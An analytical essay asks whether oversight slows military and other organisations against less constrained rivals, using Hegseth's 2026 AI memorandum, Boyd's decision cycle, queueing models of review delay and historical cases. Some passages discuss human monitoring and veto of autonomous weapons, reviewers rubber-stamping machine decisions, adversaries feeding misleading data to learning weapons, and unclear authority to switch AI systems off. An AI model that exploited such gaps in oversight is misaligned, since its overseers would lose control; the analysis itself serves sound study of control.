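# Does oversight cost organisations speed against less constrained rivals? The evidence on reliability and tempo

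## The claim that oversight costs speed

Armies, banks and network-security teams act under rules, many of which take time to follow. A commander asks a lawyer about a target, a trading firm checks an order against its limits, and an engineer waits for approval before shutting down a server. Many officials and officers believe that an organisation that stops to check will lose to a rival that does not, and they often conclude that some of the checks should be removed.

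A governed organisation must obey enforced rules, submit to review and account for what it does, whether the rules come from outside or from itself. An ungoverned adversary is a rival that supposedly acts without comparable rules, though whether any such rival exists is disputed. Oversight means any check on action, including approval beforehand, automatic limits, live monitoring by someone with the power to stop it, and review afterwards. Reliability is the share of actions that do what people intended without serious error. If a force carries out a hundred strikes and five go badly wrong, its reliability is 95 per cent.

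### The memorandum of January 2026

The bluntest official version of the claim comes from Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense). In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he told senior leaders and commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He said they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

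Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how far a system pursues the aims its makers or users intend. If he meant that, he was telling commanders to field systems that may sometimes do something else. Officials also talk of aligning offices and policies with one another, and his sentence could also mean that.

Much of the memorandum consists of orders, many with deadlines. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to arrange with vendors to give users the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. He ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the department's own rules. The "blockers" he wanted removed included obstacles in data sharing,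 testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and the security authorisations that a system needs before it can run on a military network. Any official who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show the rest of the department how fast it can go. Each has a single accountable leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to give its first demonstration. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. For all seven, the AI office has to measure how quickly tools reach users and how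 quickly operations run.

Hegseth also directed the department to use models free of vendor policies that might restrict lawful military applications, and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The law firm Holland & Knight expected tension between these terms and the safety guardrails that AI companies commonly attach, according to its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

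The published orders mostly concern how the department buys, tests, installs and updates its tools, and none mentions the approvals a commander needs before a strike. Hegseth wrote that the United States had a lead and should build on it, not that its rivals are free of rules. The line about adversaries who "do not operate under the same constraints" is a reporter's interpretation in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* and does not appear in the memorandum.

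### Boyd's decision cycle

The theory behind "speed wins" is older than military AI. Writers usually trace it to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who spent much of his retirement giving long briefings on why some sides win and others lose. He published almost nothing, and readers know his slides mostly from editions that others prepared after his death.

Boyd described conflict as a cycle that each side repeats of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. In a dogfight, for example, one pilot sees the other's aircraft bank (observe). He recognises the start of a turn that will make him overshoot, because he has trained against it many times (orient). He picks a counter-move (decide) and flies it (act), which changes what both pilots see next.

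Boyd thought that the pilot who could switch manoeuvres more quickly had the advantage in a fight, and he applied the same idea to armies. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd (2018) advised his audiences to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, to get inside the adversary's cycle. His text therefore does support people who cite him in favour of speed. But he valued speed for its psychological effect. An opponent who faces quick and irregular changes cannot form an accurate picture of events and becomes confused. By that reasoning, a side that moves quickly but predictably loses much of the benefit.

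Grant Hammond, who edited that volume, says Boyd's "rapidity" includes judging when to slow down. In his foreword to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* by Brown and Osinga (2025), he complains that many people have misrepresented the loop as a way to win by speeding up.

The popular version neglects the orientation step. Boyd (2026), in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, called orientation the Schwerpunkt, a German military term for the point of main effort, because people's culture, experience and current circumstances shape what they notice, decide and do. If the orientation is wrong, a faster cycle only leads to the wrong action sooner. Boyd also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and eventually chaos.

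Even so, he did not champion review. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that they hardly needed explicit orders, and he listed the Battle of the Somme among the failures of rigid top-down control. He thought control should mean assessing what a force is doing without interfering. Having a lawyer review strikes afterwards would meet that standard, but requiring the lawyer's approval before anybody fires probably would not.

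Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd on his later briefings, goes further in separating him from the slogan. In *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Richards (2020) denies that Boyd ever claimed a decisive advantage from going round the loop faster. That is a little generous, given the slide about a faster tempo, but Boyd's only diagram of the loop supports Richards on the main point. It includes a link straight from orientation to action, so the loop is not a simple circle, and people who understand a situation well can act without a separate decision.

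Richards also quotes a British officer, Jim Storr, who thought that there was no loop. An army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently 24 to carry it out, so its loop should last 36 hours or more, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr's explanation was that forces observe, orient and act continuously but make decisions only occasionally. Anyone who adds the length of an oversight review to the length of the loop assumes that everything else stops during the review.

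The benefits of waiting sometimes outweigh the delay. Richards notes that fighters in insurgencies commonly slow operations on purpose, and that car makers have shortened total design time by delaying decisions until they would not have to reopen them.

### Three kinds of speed

Hegseth wanted the department to "weaponize learning speed" and, in the same sentence, to treat "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive. Learning speed, cycle time and adoption rates are different quantities, and a check can slow one without affecting the others.

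Tactical speed is how quickly an organisation completes one decision cycle in a live contest, such as the minutes between a drone spotting a missile launcher and someone firing at it. A rule that a senior officer must approve the strike affects this speed. Adaptation speed is how quickly an organisation changes its methods after a rival changes theirs. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives the example of Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield-information system whose developers delivered updates in days while units were using it in combat. Fielding speed is how quickly an organisation puts new tools into use. Her example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to detect objects in surveillance video, which went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year.

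The 30-day target for new models concerns fielding speed. Testing and security certification can delay a tool's release by months, but they do not lengthen the time before a shot once soldiers have the tool. Evidence that certification is slow therefore does not show whether legal review of strikes is slow, or vice versa.

Tempo is the rate at which an organisation sustains actions over time, as distinct from the speed of a single action. A unit can act very fast once and still have a low tempo if it then spends a week repairing the damage.

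Gaining one kind of speed can also mean losing another. Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, asks readers to imagine two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed but run their AI systems on different settings. One team fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a person to check. The teams are no longer coordinated, so the strike comes late and aircraft waste fuel watching the same ground twice. A thought experiment cannot show how often this happens, but it gives a plausible way that a force could become slower in action by adopting tools before agreeing how to use them. Kreps does not want to slow adoption. She argues that speed is "necessary but not sufficient" for advantage, and that doctrine, training and accountability have to keep up with the tools.

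### Four premises

Put in full, the claim is that a governed organisation loses to a less constrained rival because of its oversight. For that to be true, four things have to be true together:

1. Oversight adds time.
2. The added time loses contests.
3. The rival bears no comparable delay.
4. The errors that oversight prevents are worth less than the time it costs.

Whether oversight adds time depends on its form and on which kind of speed is at issue. Prior approval can hold up an action until somebody answers, while an automatic limit may take a fraction of a second. Review afterwards takes no time before the action, although people who expect it may act more carefully and therefore more slowly. With pre-authorisation, a superior permits a defined class of actions in advance, so the delay comes earlier, when there is less time pressure, and nobody has to ask at the time of action.

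Whether the added time makes an organisation lose depends on the kind of contest. In a first-mover contest, whoever acts first takes the whole gain, so a delay matters only if it is long enough to change who acts first. Missile interception is the clearest example, because a correct decision is worthless after impact. In a cumulative contest, such as a counterinsurgency campaign, the outcome depends on the sum of many actions and errors, so an hour's delay must be weighed against the lasting effects of a mistake.

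The claim that a less constrained rival is faster compares two delays, so evidence about one side cannot establish it. In *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Enow describes what some strategists call the "democracy speed gap". She writes that an authoritarian government can order an AI system into use without parliamentary debate, public consultation or court review, while a democratic one may need months or years. Enow accepts that the speed is real but doubts its value, because nobody can challenge the system when it fails. Her comparison concerns how quickly governments field systems, and it covers only formal, legal checks. Officials in a government that faces no court review may still wait for a superior's permission, which also takes time.

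Someone can also want fewer checks without believing anything about rivals. A department that only wants to be faster than it was last year has a reason to cut delay, however fast its adversaries are. Hegseth, who wrote of protecting an American lead, argued more or less this way.

The premise about errors is the one he asserted outright, without estimating either side of the comparison. Testing it would require knowing how many errors a given check catches, how serious each would have been, how long the check takes and what the organisation would have done with that time. The answer may well differ between checks within the same headquarters, and even a quick check fails the comparison if it catches no errors.

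### Defenders and critics

Within the Pentagon, Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Barrier Removal Board, support the claim. Michael has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, published a more careful defence in a 2026 opinion article.

That article starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). AI can shrink the observe and orient steps almost to nothing, but as long as a person decides, the whole cycle runs at human speed. If an adversary lets the machine decide as well, its cycle will be shorter by orders of magnitude, and a human review step can then be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". The article adds that reviewers under pressure often cannot check what the machine has done and approve it anyway, which leaves the organisation slower but no safer.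 The remedy is either to make the review effective, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or to admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls to suit.

The writer limits this argument to a specific class of decisions. It also depends on adversaries being willing to take people out of the cycle altogether, and the writer names no state that has done so. Boyd would have had a different objection. He thought orientation came from a lifetime's experience, and sorting reports by machine in seconds does not obviously achieve it.

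In *The Politics of Speed* (United Nations University, April 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, one of the critics, argues for "deliberate friction" in decisions about war. He asks what happens when both sides are fast. Suppose one state's AI system puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent and moves its forces into a defensive posture. The other state's system interprets the movement as preparation for war and responds, which appears to confirm the original forecast. Each side is now reacting to a prediction, and the exchange may be over before diplomats can intervene. A pause for human judgement gives somebody the chance to notice this, so Marwala would accept a slightly slower system if people can follow its reasoning. He wants limits on how quickly models retrain without human oversight, records that investigators can audit, and people in control of decisions in key geopolitical crises.

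Marwala describes a scenario but cites no case of it. He also fears a war that neither side chose, while the Cipher Brief writer fears defeat by a faster opponent. Their positions are closer than their titles suggest. Marwala grants that a three-second wait for a distant server can be critical against a hypersonic missile, and the Cipher Brief writer grants that people add real value in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. They disagree about how to treat the decisions that fall between these cases.

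## How a review step changes the length of a decision

The premise that oversight adds time is the easiest of the four to examine, because much of the delay can be calculated. It depends on when reviewers check actions, how many they check and whether a reviewer is free when a case arrives.

### Five forms of check

| Form of check | Delay at the moment of action | When the delay grows |
|---|---|---|
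| Approval of each action | The review itself, plus the wait for a free reviewer | Requests arrive almost as fast as reviewers can clear them |
| Pre-authorisation | None inside the permitted class | A case falls outside the class and somebody has to ask |
| Automatic limits | Usually a fraction of a second | An action breaks a limit, and the system stops or calls a person |
| Monitoring with a veto | None unless the monitor steps in | The system has to hold its action so that the monitor can object |
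| Later review | None | People grow cautious because they expect the review |

Only approval of each action routinely adds a reviewer's working time to the decision cycle. The other forms move that work outside the cycle or give it to a machine, but an unusual case can bring the delay back. Suppose a commander permits a unit to shoot down any unmarked drone within two kilometres of its base. The unit can fire at once at a drone one kilometre away, but it has to ask before firing at one that is two and a half kilometres away. A broader permission would send fewer cases back for approval, but it would also cover cases the commander never imagined. People who set automatic limits, such as the pre-trade risk checks that brokers run on orders, face the same trade-off.

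Even when an action goes ahead unless someone objects, the supervisor needs time to decide whether to veto it. Burak Oktenli, who researches authority over autonomous systems, argues in an opinion article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that if a machine finishes acting before its supervisor can react, nobody has really authorised the action. For example, if a drone strikes five seconds after choosing a target, an operator who needs ten seconds to study the picture cannot intervene in time.

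Oktenli proposes that the system wait for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. That caps the delay, but a commander who is busy or out of contact will lose some legitimate strikes. He would let machines carry out low-stakes, reversible actions alone, such as gathering more sensor data. He rejects slowing everything to human speed, arguing that an adversary would not do the same, but he offers no evidence about any particular adversary.

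US targeting doctrine may be moving from approval towards monitoring. In a revision approved in April 2026, the Pentagon says that humans currently initiate actions, and envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice did shift to monitoring, actions would no longer wait for approval, and protection against errors would depend on how quickly the monitor could react.

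A review held after a decision comes too late to prevent an error in it, so it can help only with later decisions, and only if somebody keeps watching. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

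### Reviewing the weapon instead of each shot

An organisation can also review a tool once, before anyone uses it. The main US example is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

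Once troops have the weapon, they do not go back to those officials for permission to fire. Commanders and operators still have to obey the law of war and their rules of engagement, and designers must leave them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator.

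The senior reviews affect how quickly a weapon is first fielded, and they can also slow later changes to it. If engineers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, so that it falls outside the earlier approval, the new version needs both reviews again. The same applies if they expect substantially different enemy countermeasures. This rule could seriously hinder an army that wanted to update its autonomous weapons every few days, as Ukrainian developers do with their battlefield software.

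It is hard to tell how much delay the directive has caused. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the reviews do not cover laboratory work and field experiments, and that the deputy secretary can waive them for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the waiver a loophole, cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. If so, the review had not directly held up any weapon in its first seven years, though it may have discouraged engineers from proposing autonomous weapons.

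Clearer rules can save time. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits and replaced a vague process with one people could follow, supported by a flowchart and a working group.

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency proposes extending the directive's approach to general-purpose AI models, with testers accrediting each model for a specific use. The writer argues that there is no need to choose between safety and performance, because an accurate system is also a safe one. That is reasonable as a description of the finished tool, but testers still need time to establish that it is accurate, so accreditation still delays fielding.

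Review before fielding also depends on the weapon staying much as it was when the reviewers saw it. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says that systems that keep learning from new data after deployment may drift from the behaviour testers certified, and that an enemy can deliberately feed them misleading data. The article's examples from Ukraine involve drones that reportedly attacked without an operator, not drones that learned in combat, so the concern is still about future weapons.

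The 2023 rules may not last. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring said in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

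### What happens when reviews queue

Where people do approve individual actions, most of the delay can come from waiting for a reviewer. A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows why.

Mean cycle = base time + share reviewed × time in review

Time in review = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − reviews arriving per hour)

The second line is the standard result for a queue with a single server. It assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order, that cases arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. Time in review includes the wait and the review itself, and it rises steeply as the reviewer's spare capacity runs out.

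Suppose a team takes 10 minutes to make a decision, makes 10 decisions an hour and sends 20 per cent of them to a reviewer who can handle four an hour. The reviewer then receives two cases an hour, half of their capacity, and the average case spends half an hour in review. Averaged over all decisions, review adds six minutes, which raises the mean time per decision from 10 minutes to 16.

If AI cuts the base time to two minutes and the team uses the time saved to make 18 decisions an hour, the reviewer receives 3.6 cases an hour and can still handle only four.

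| Situation | Base time | Decisions per hour | Reviews arriving and possible per hour | Time in review | Mean cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 min | 10 | 2 and 4 | 30 min | 16 min |
| AI shortens the base time only | 2 min | 10 | 2 and 4 | 30 min | 8 min |
| AI also raises the volume | 2 min | 18 | 3.6 and 4 | 150 min | 32 min |
| Same volume, double the review capacity | 2 min | 18 | 3.6 and 8 | 14 min | 5 min |

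The team now does its own work five times faster, but its mean cycle has doubled to 32 minutes, of which 27 are waiting in the queue, three are review and two are the team's own work. The cycle lengthened because volume rose; at the old volume, the faster work would have halved it. At 20 decisions an hour, cases would arrive as fast as the reviewer could clear them, and the queue would never settle at a stable length.

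The 32-minute average also combines two very different times. Four in five decisions skip review and take two minutes, while the fifth takes more than two and a half hours. If the team can work on other cases while some wait, it still completes 18 decisions an hour, up from 10 before. Its tempo has risen even though its average decision is slower, so an official who measured only one of these could report either an improvement or a decline.

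The figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the mean cycle would be about 18 minutes instead of 32. If the organisation doubled capacity by hiring a second reviewer rather than making the first twice as fast, the mean would be nearly six minutes instead of five. Real requests may also come in bursts, which lengthens queues, and tired reviewers may clear a backlog by reading less carefully. Under any of these assumptions, people wait much longer for a reviewer who is almost fully busy than for one with time to spare.

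Cutting the share of decisions that go to review from 20 to 10 per cent would shorten the mean cycle exactly as much as doubling the reviewer's capacity. But it would leave more decisions unchecked, so it makes sense only if the team can tell which ones matter. The Pentagon's chief information officer made such a distinction in September 2026 for software that developers write with AI. Teams must test and review all such code, and a human must approve changes to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

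Review capacity depends partly on staffing. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people. By February 2026 the division, which serves a department with more than 300 AI projects, had filled only three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest, KJZZ reported from the GAO's findings. The division helps to teach project teams the department's AI guidelines and does not approve strikes, so its vacancies do not measure any queue for approval. But officials told the GAO that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help project teams to follow them.

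Hegseth tried a different remedy for counter-drone weapons in a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026. He told reviewers to reuse approvals other parts of the government had already given, grant interim approvals where tests showed low or manageable risk, and finish legal reviews of these weapons within about ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. He also barred the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change created a new risk.

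Reusing old approvals reduces the number of cases in the queue and should save time without losing much protection if the circumstances are comparable. A ten-day deadline adds no reviewers, so an overloaded office will either miss it or rush its reviews. The memorandum concerns fielding and leaves the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations unchanged, according to the department's announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

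### When fewer errors repay the delay

A slower cycle can still be the better one if it prevents enough costly mistakes. Suppose that a team finishes one action before starting the next. Without review, an action takes 10 minutes and goes wrong 10 per cent of the time. With review, it takes 16 minutes and goes wrong 2 per cent of the time. Let G be the gain from a right action and L the loss from a wrong one. The average value per minute is then:

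Without review: (0.90G − 0.10L) ÷ 10

With review: (0.98G − 0.02L) ÷ 16

Review pays when the second figure is larger than the first. Multiplying both by 160 gives:

9.8G − 0.2L > 14.4G − 1.6L

1.4L > 4.6G

L > 3.3G (approximately)

Review is worth the delay when a wrong action loses more than about 3.3 times the value a right one gains. If the loss equals the gain, the unreviewed team does better, producing 4.8 units of value an hour against the reviewed team's 3.6. If the loss is five times the gain, the reviewed team does better, producing 3.3 units an hour against 2.4, although it completes fewer than four actions an hour and the unreviewed team completes six.

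This threshold assumes that review is very effective. Reviewers examine only a fifth of the decisions, so to cut the error rate from 10 to 2 per cent they have to receive at least eight of every ten errors and correct them. If the team picked cases for review at random, even a perfect reviewer could cut the rate only to 8 per cent, and the threshold would rise to 6.5. If reviewers cancelled bad actions without replacing them with good ones, the threshold would be about 3.9.

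Queues also affect whether review is worthwhile. If an AI-assisted cycle takes two minutes without review and 32 with it, and error rates stay the same, the loss from a wrong action would have to be about 8.5 times the gain from a right one to justify review. Reviewers would still be catching as many errors as before. An organisation that understaffs its reviewers can therefore create evidence that review is not worth the time.

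The calculation is biased against review in one respect, because it assumes that the team sits idle while a case waits. If the team can work on other cases and a late action is as valuable as an early one, review does not reduce the number of actions per hour. The lower error rate is then almost entirely a benefit, and the only remaining drawback is the reviewer's time.

### Deadlines and first-mover contests

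In a cumulative contest, fewer mistakes can make up for fewer actions, so it makes sense to add up gains and losses over many actions. This method fails in a first-mover contest such as missile interception.

Suppose a missile will land in 12 minutes, and an unreviewed decision always takes 10 minutes and a reviewed one 16. An unreviewed decision to intercept comes in time and is right 90 per cent of the time. A reviewed decision would be right 98 per cent of the time, but it would come four minutes after the missile landed. The commander can therefore either fire without review or not fire. Firing is worthwhile if 0.90G is greater than 0.10L, where G is the gain from a right shot and L is the loss from a wrong one, so the loss must be less than nine times the gain.

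The earlier threshold therefore leads to the wrong choice whenever the harm from a mistaken shot is between 3.3 and nine times the gain. A commander who followed it would order a review that guarantees failure, even though an unreviewed shot would still do more good than harm on average. If the harm is more than nine times the gain, for instance because the object on the radar might well be an airliner, the commander should hold fire even though there is no time left to check.

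Removing the review helps only if the deadline falls between the cycle times with and without it. If the missile lands in 20 minutes, the commander can have the review and still fire in time, and if it lands in eight, the decision comes too late even without the review. In a race, the rival's speed sets the deadline. The average cycle time can greatly understate how many races an organisation would lose because of the review. In the queue model before AI, the average was 16 minutes, but a decision that went to review took 40.

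Organisations can deal with such contests by carrying out the check earlier. Directive 3000.09 exempts from its senior reviews certain weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and similar platforms against attacks too sudden or too numerous for slower methods. An operator must supervise these weapons, which may select and engage only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, not people. They still go through the ordinary approvals for buying and fielding. The exemption makes it easier to field weapons that can fire without approval of each shot, for cases in which approval would come too late. It does not make any individual shot faster, because the reviews it removes would have taken place long before.

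### Layers of review and the governance inversion hypothesis

Large organisations rarely have only one reviewer. If two reviewers in the queue model had to approve the same cases in turn, a case would spend one hour in review before AI was introduced and five hours afterwards. The mean cycle would rise from 22 to 62 minutes. A second reviewer might catch errors that the first missed, but organisations would need to weigh that benefit against the extra time.

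Victor Frimpong, a lecturer at SBS Swiss Business School, thinks layers of oversight can do more than add delay. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), he suggests that growing regulation can leave an organisation with more formal governance of its AI systems and less real control over them. In his example of an AI system for lending, the technology team runs the system, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers manage liability, another team looks after the data, and operational managers act on the results. All of them help oversee the system, but it may be unclear who can switch it off.

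He proposes four ways this happens: authority scatters across departments, committees form without the power to stop anything, outside vendors control the technology, and people who fear liability hesitate to act. The last leads him to claim that more complex governance and more layers of procedure make an organisation slower and less coherent when it has to intervene in an AI system. He expects the effect to be strongest where the AI is complex, the organisation depends heavily on vendors, and its overseers have little authority.

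Frimpong has not tested the hypothesis. He calls his propositions exploratory, says they need systematic testing across sectors, and suggests an index that could measure the gap between formal governance and actual control. The paper draws on older research into how complex procedures hamper organisations under pressure, which makes the idea plausible, but contains no measurements of how long any organisation took to intervene.

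In *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings*, van de Poll (2026) presents a related theory that tries to express layering as a formula. It starts from the observation that organisations keep adding controls and seldom remove old ones. Most controls help with one aim and hurt another, so part of the organisation's effort cancels itself out. Suppose an approval step improves safety by three points and reduces speed by two. Its total influence is five points and its net effect is one point, so van de Poll would say that internal conflict has wasted four fifths of its influence.

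The example works only if someone has already decided how many points of speed a point of safety is worth, which is the same problem as choosing L and G. The formula for realised performance is also flawed, because it simplifies to effort multiplied by the size of the net effect, whether that effect is good or bad. A control that did more harm than good would therefore count as an improvement.

Frimpong's claim about speed concerns how quickly people can stop or correct an AI system that is going wrong. Slowness there is a failure of oversight itself, so even if tests supported his claim, they would not show that oversight makes an organisation slower to act against a rival. He does not argue against regulation. He wants organisations to give clearly identified people the power to halt a system and the technical access to know when they should, which could make the organisation both safer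 and quicker.

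## Central approval and delegated authority in command

Two armies can apply the same rule to the same strike and take very different amounts of time to decide. A captain at the scene who has authority to judge whether the strike is allowed can decide in seconds, but one who has to refer the question to the capital may wait days. So it matters whether the delay comes from the rule itself or from the distance between the people who face a decision and the person authorised to make it.

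### Small groups in the laboratory

In the late 1940s Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out a mathematical way to describe who in a group can communicate with whom. His student Harold Leavitt then tried it on people. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, divided 100 MIT undergraduates into 20 groups of five. Each student received a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. The students sat behind partitions and could communicate only by passing written notes through slots, some of which Leavitt blocked.

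In the "wheel", four students could write only to the fifth, who sat at the centre. In the "circle", each could write to two neighbours. The "chain" was a circle with one link missing, and the "Y" had a central member with three neighbours, one of whom passed notes on to the fifth student. Five groups worked in each network, and each group solved 15 problems. The figures below are averages per group.

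| Network | Fastest correct solution | Fewest messages for a correct solution | Errors over 15 problems | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50 seconds | 19.6 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| Chain | 53 seconds | 11.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Y | 35 seconds | 9.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Wheel | 32 seconds | 8.0 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

At their best, the most centralised groups were much faster than the circle groups. They also left fewer errors uncorrected, although the circle groups caught about 61 per cent of their own. Leavitt had calculated that a perfectly organised circle could solve the problem in three rounds of messages, the minimum for any group of five. But no circle group settled on a consistent method, whereas the wheel groups usually had one by the fourth or fifth problem. The person at the centre of the wheel had an obvious job, so nobody had to negotiate over who would do it.

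One wheel group shows the risk of relying on a central member. Its central member mistook the notes he received for answers and passed them on as answers, and the whole group was stuck for several problems. That group accounts for much of the wheel's errors. In the last eight problems, after that group had recovered, wheel groups averaged 0.6 errors and circle groups 7.6.

Leavitt warned that he had "not really tested patterns for differences in speed", because most of the time went on writing and passing notes. Only the comparison of fastest solutions was statistically significant. The students on the rim of the wheel enjoyed their work least. Leavitt expected such arrangements not to last, but a 50-minute session was too short to test that.

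A later experiment favoured the other side. Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, used ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players act as intelligence analysts. They try to work out who will carry out a terrorist attack, against what target, where and when. The software hands out 68 clues in stages, and no player receives enough to solve the plot alone.

In the hierarchy version, an overall leader supervised four team leaders, who each had three analysts. Each team handled one of the four questions and could see only its own shared screen, while the overall leader could see all four screens. In the "edge" version, named after the idea of moving power to the edges of an organisation, nobody was in charge and everyone could see every screen. Players in both versions could send clues directly to anyone.

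Sixty-eight people took part in four groups, each of which played four times. One group always played as an edge organisation and another always as a hierarchy. The other two started in opposite forms and swapped halfway through. Leweling and Nissen scored speed from 0, for the slowest answer in any session, towards 1 for faster answers. Edge players averaged 0.47 and hierarchy players 0.33, a difference of about nine minutes in a game that lasted roughly an hour. Accuracy was 0.69 for edge players and 0.66 for hierarchy players, too close to count as a real difference.

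Nearly all of the speed advantage came from the two groups that switched, which could exchange short notes setting out players' current theories of the plot. Edge players could send a note to anyone, but hierarchy players could send one only to their immediate superior or subordinates. With notes, the edge players finished about 14 minutes sooner. Without them, the two forms were about equally fast, though that comparison is weaker because it compares doctoral students with a group that had special-operations or intelligence backgrounds. The hierarchy seems to have lost time when people had to pass interpretations up and down a chain, but hardly any when they passed only facts.

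Another weakness of the experiment is that its main tests treated the 210 answers from 68 players as separate observations, even though many came from the same people in the same teams. This makes the speed result look more certain than it is.

The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to. Leavitt's problem was simple enough for one person to collate everything in seconds, so sending everything to one person helped. Working out the ELICIT plot required people to interpret clues together, and the hierarchy restricted how they could do it. Manso, who ran ELICIT with software agents in place of people, found that more networked groups built up more shared information, but that an intermediate form called "Coordinated C2" (command and control) achieved the most for the effort it took.

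Such teams are a doubtful guide to armies. The ELICIT players were students, but they averaged 36 years of age and nearly 12 years of work experience, and all had served in the military or government, which made them closer to staff officers than most students are. Still, none was working as an intelligence analyst, they could not talk to one another, and no enemy was trying to deceive or kill them. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* describes laboratory groups like Leavitt's as "stripped of the complexities" of large organisations. Above all, nobody in either experiment had to ask permission to act. The experiments measure how the flow of information affects speed, which is only part of how an approval chain affects a force in combat.

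### Target approval over Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanian population. The approval chain was very long. All 19 member governments had to support the campaign, and several wanted to examine individual targets before NATO bombed them.

According to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), the commanding general approved 778 fixed targets, such as bridges and factories, but 495 of them also needed approval from someone above him, who could be the US president and defence secretary, NATO's council or individual allies. This further review often delayed a target's approval by two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the war ended.

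The delays also limited what the bombing could achieve. Planners trying to stop production at an oil refinery submitted several targets there but received approval for only some, so the refinery was never completely out of action. Governments sometimes withdrew approval while aircraft were on their way. Officers complained that approvals came too irregularly to provide enough targets for their aircraft.

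In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Michael Short, the US general who ran the air campaign, describes the daily approval process. He sent out a list of the next day's targets and waited while each country asked its capital whether its pilots could take part. He gave the target to another country if a refusal came early, but cancelled the strike if the aircraft were already in the air.

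Short accepted the need for oversight. He says that military lawyers reviewed every target and that this "is the way it has to be". He wanted political leaders to approve whole categories of targets, such as power grids or command posts, and to list any individual targets that he must not hit. He would then choose what to strike and when. This pre-authorisation would have kept the legal review and the political veto while removing most of the waiting.

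The allies may not have agreed to approve targets by category. The governments differed over what counted as a lawful target, and some feared that civilian deaths would turn their voters against the war. A government that objected to bombing two particular power stations might have refused the whole category if it could not exclude them. Governments could perhaps tolerate the campaign because they did not have to approve much of it at once.

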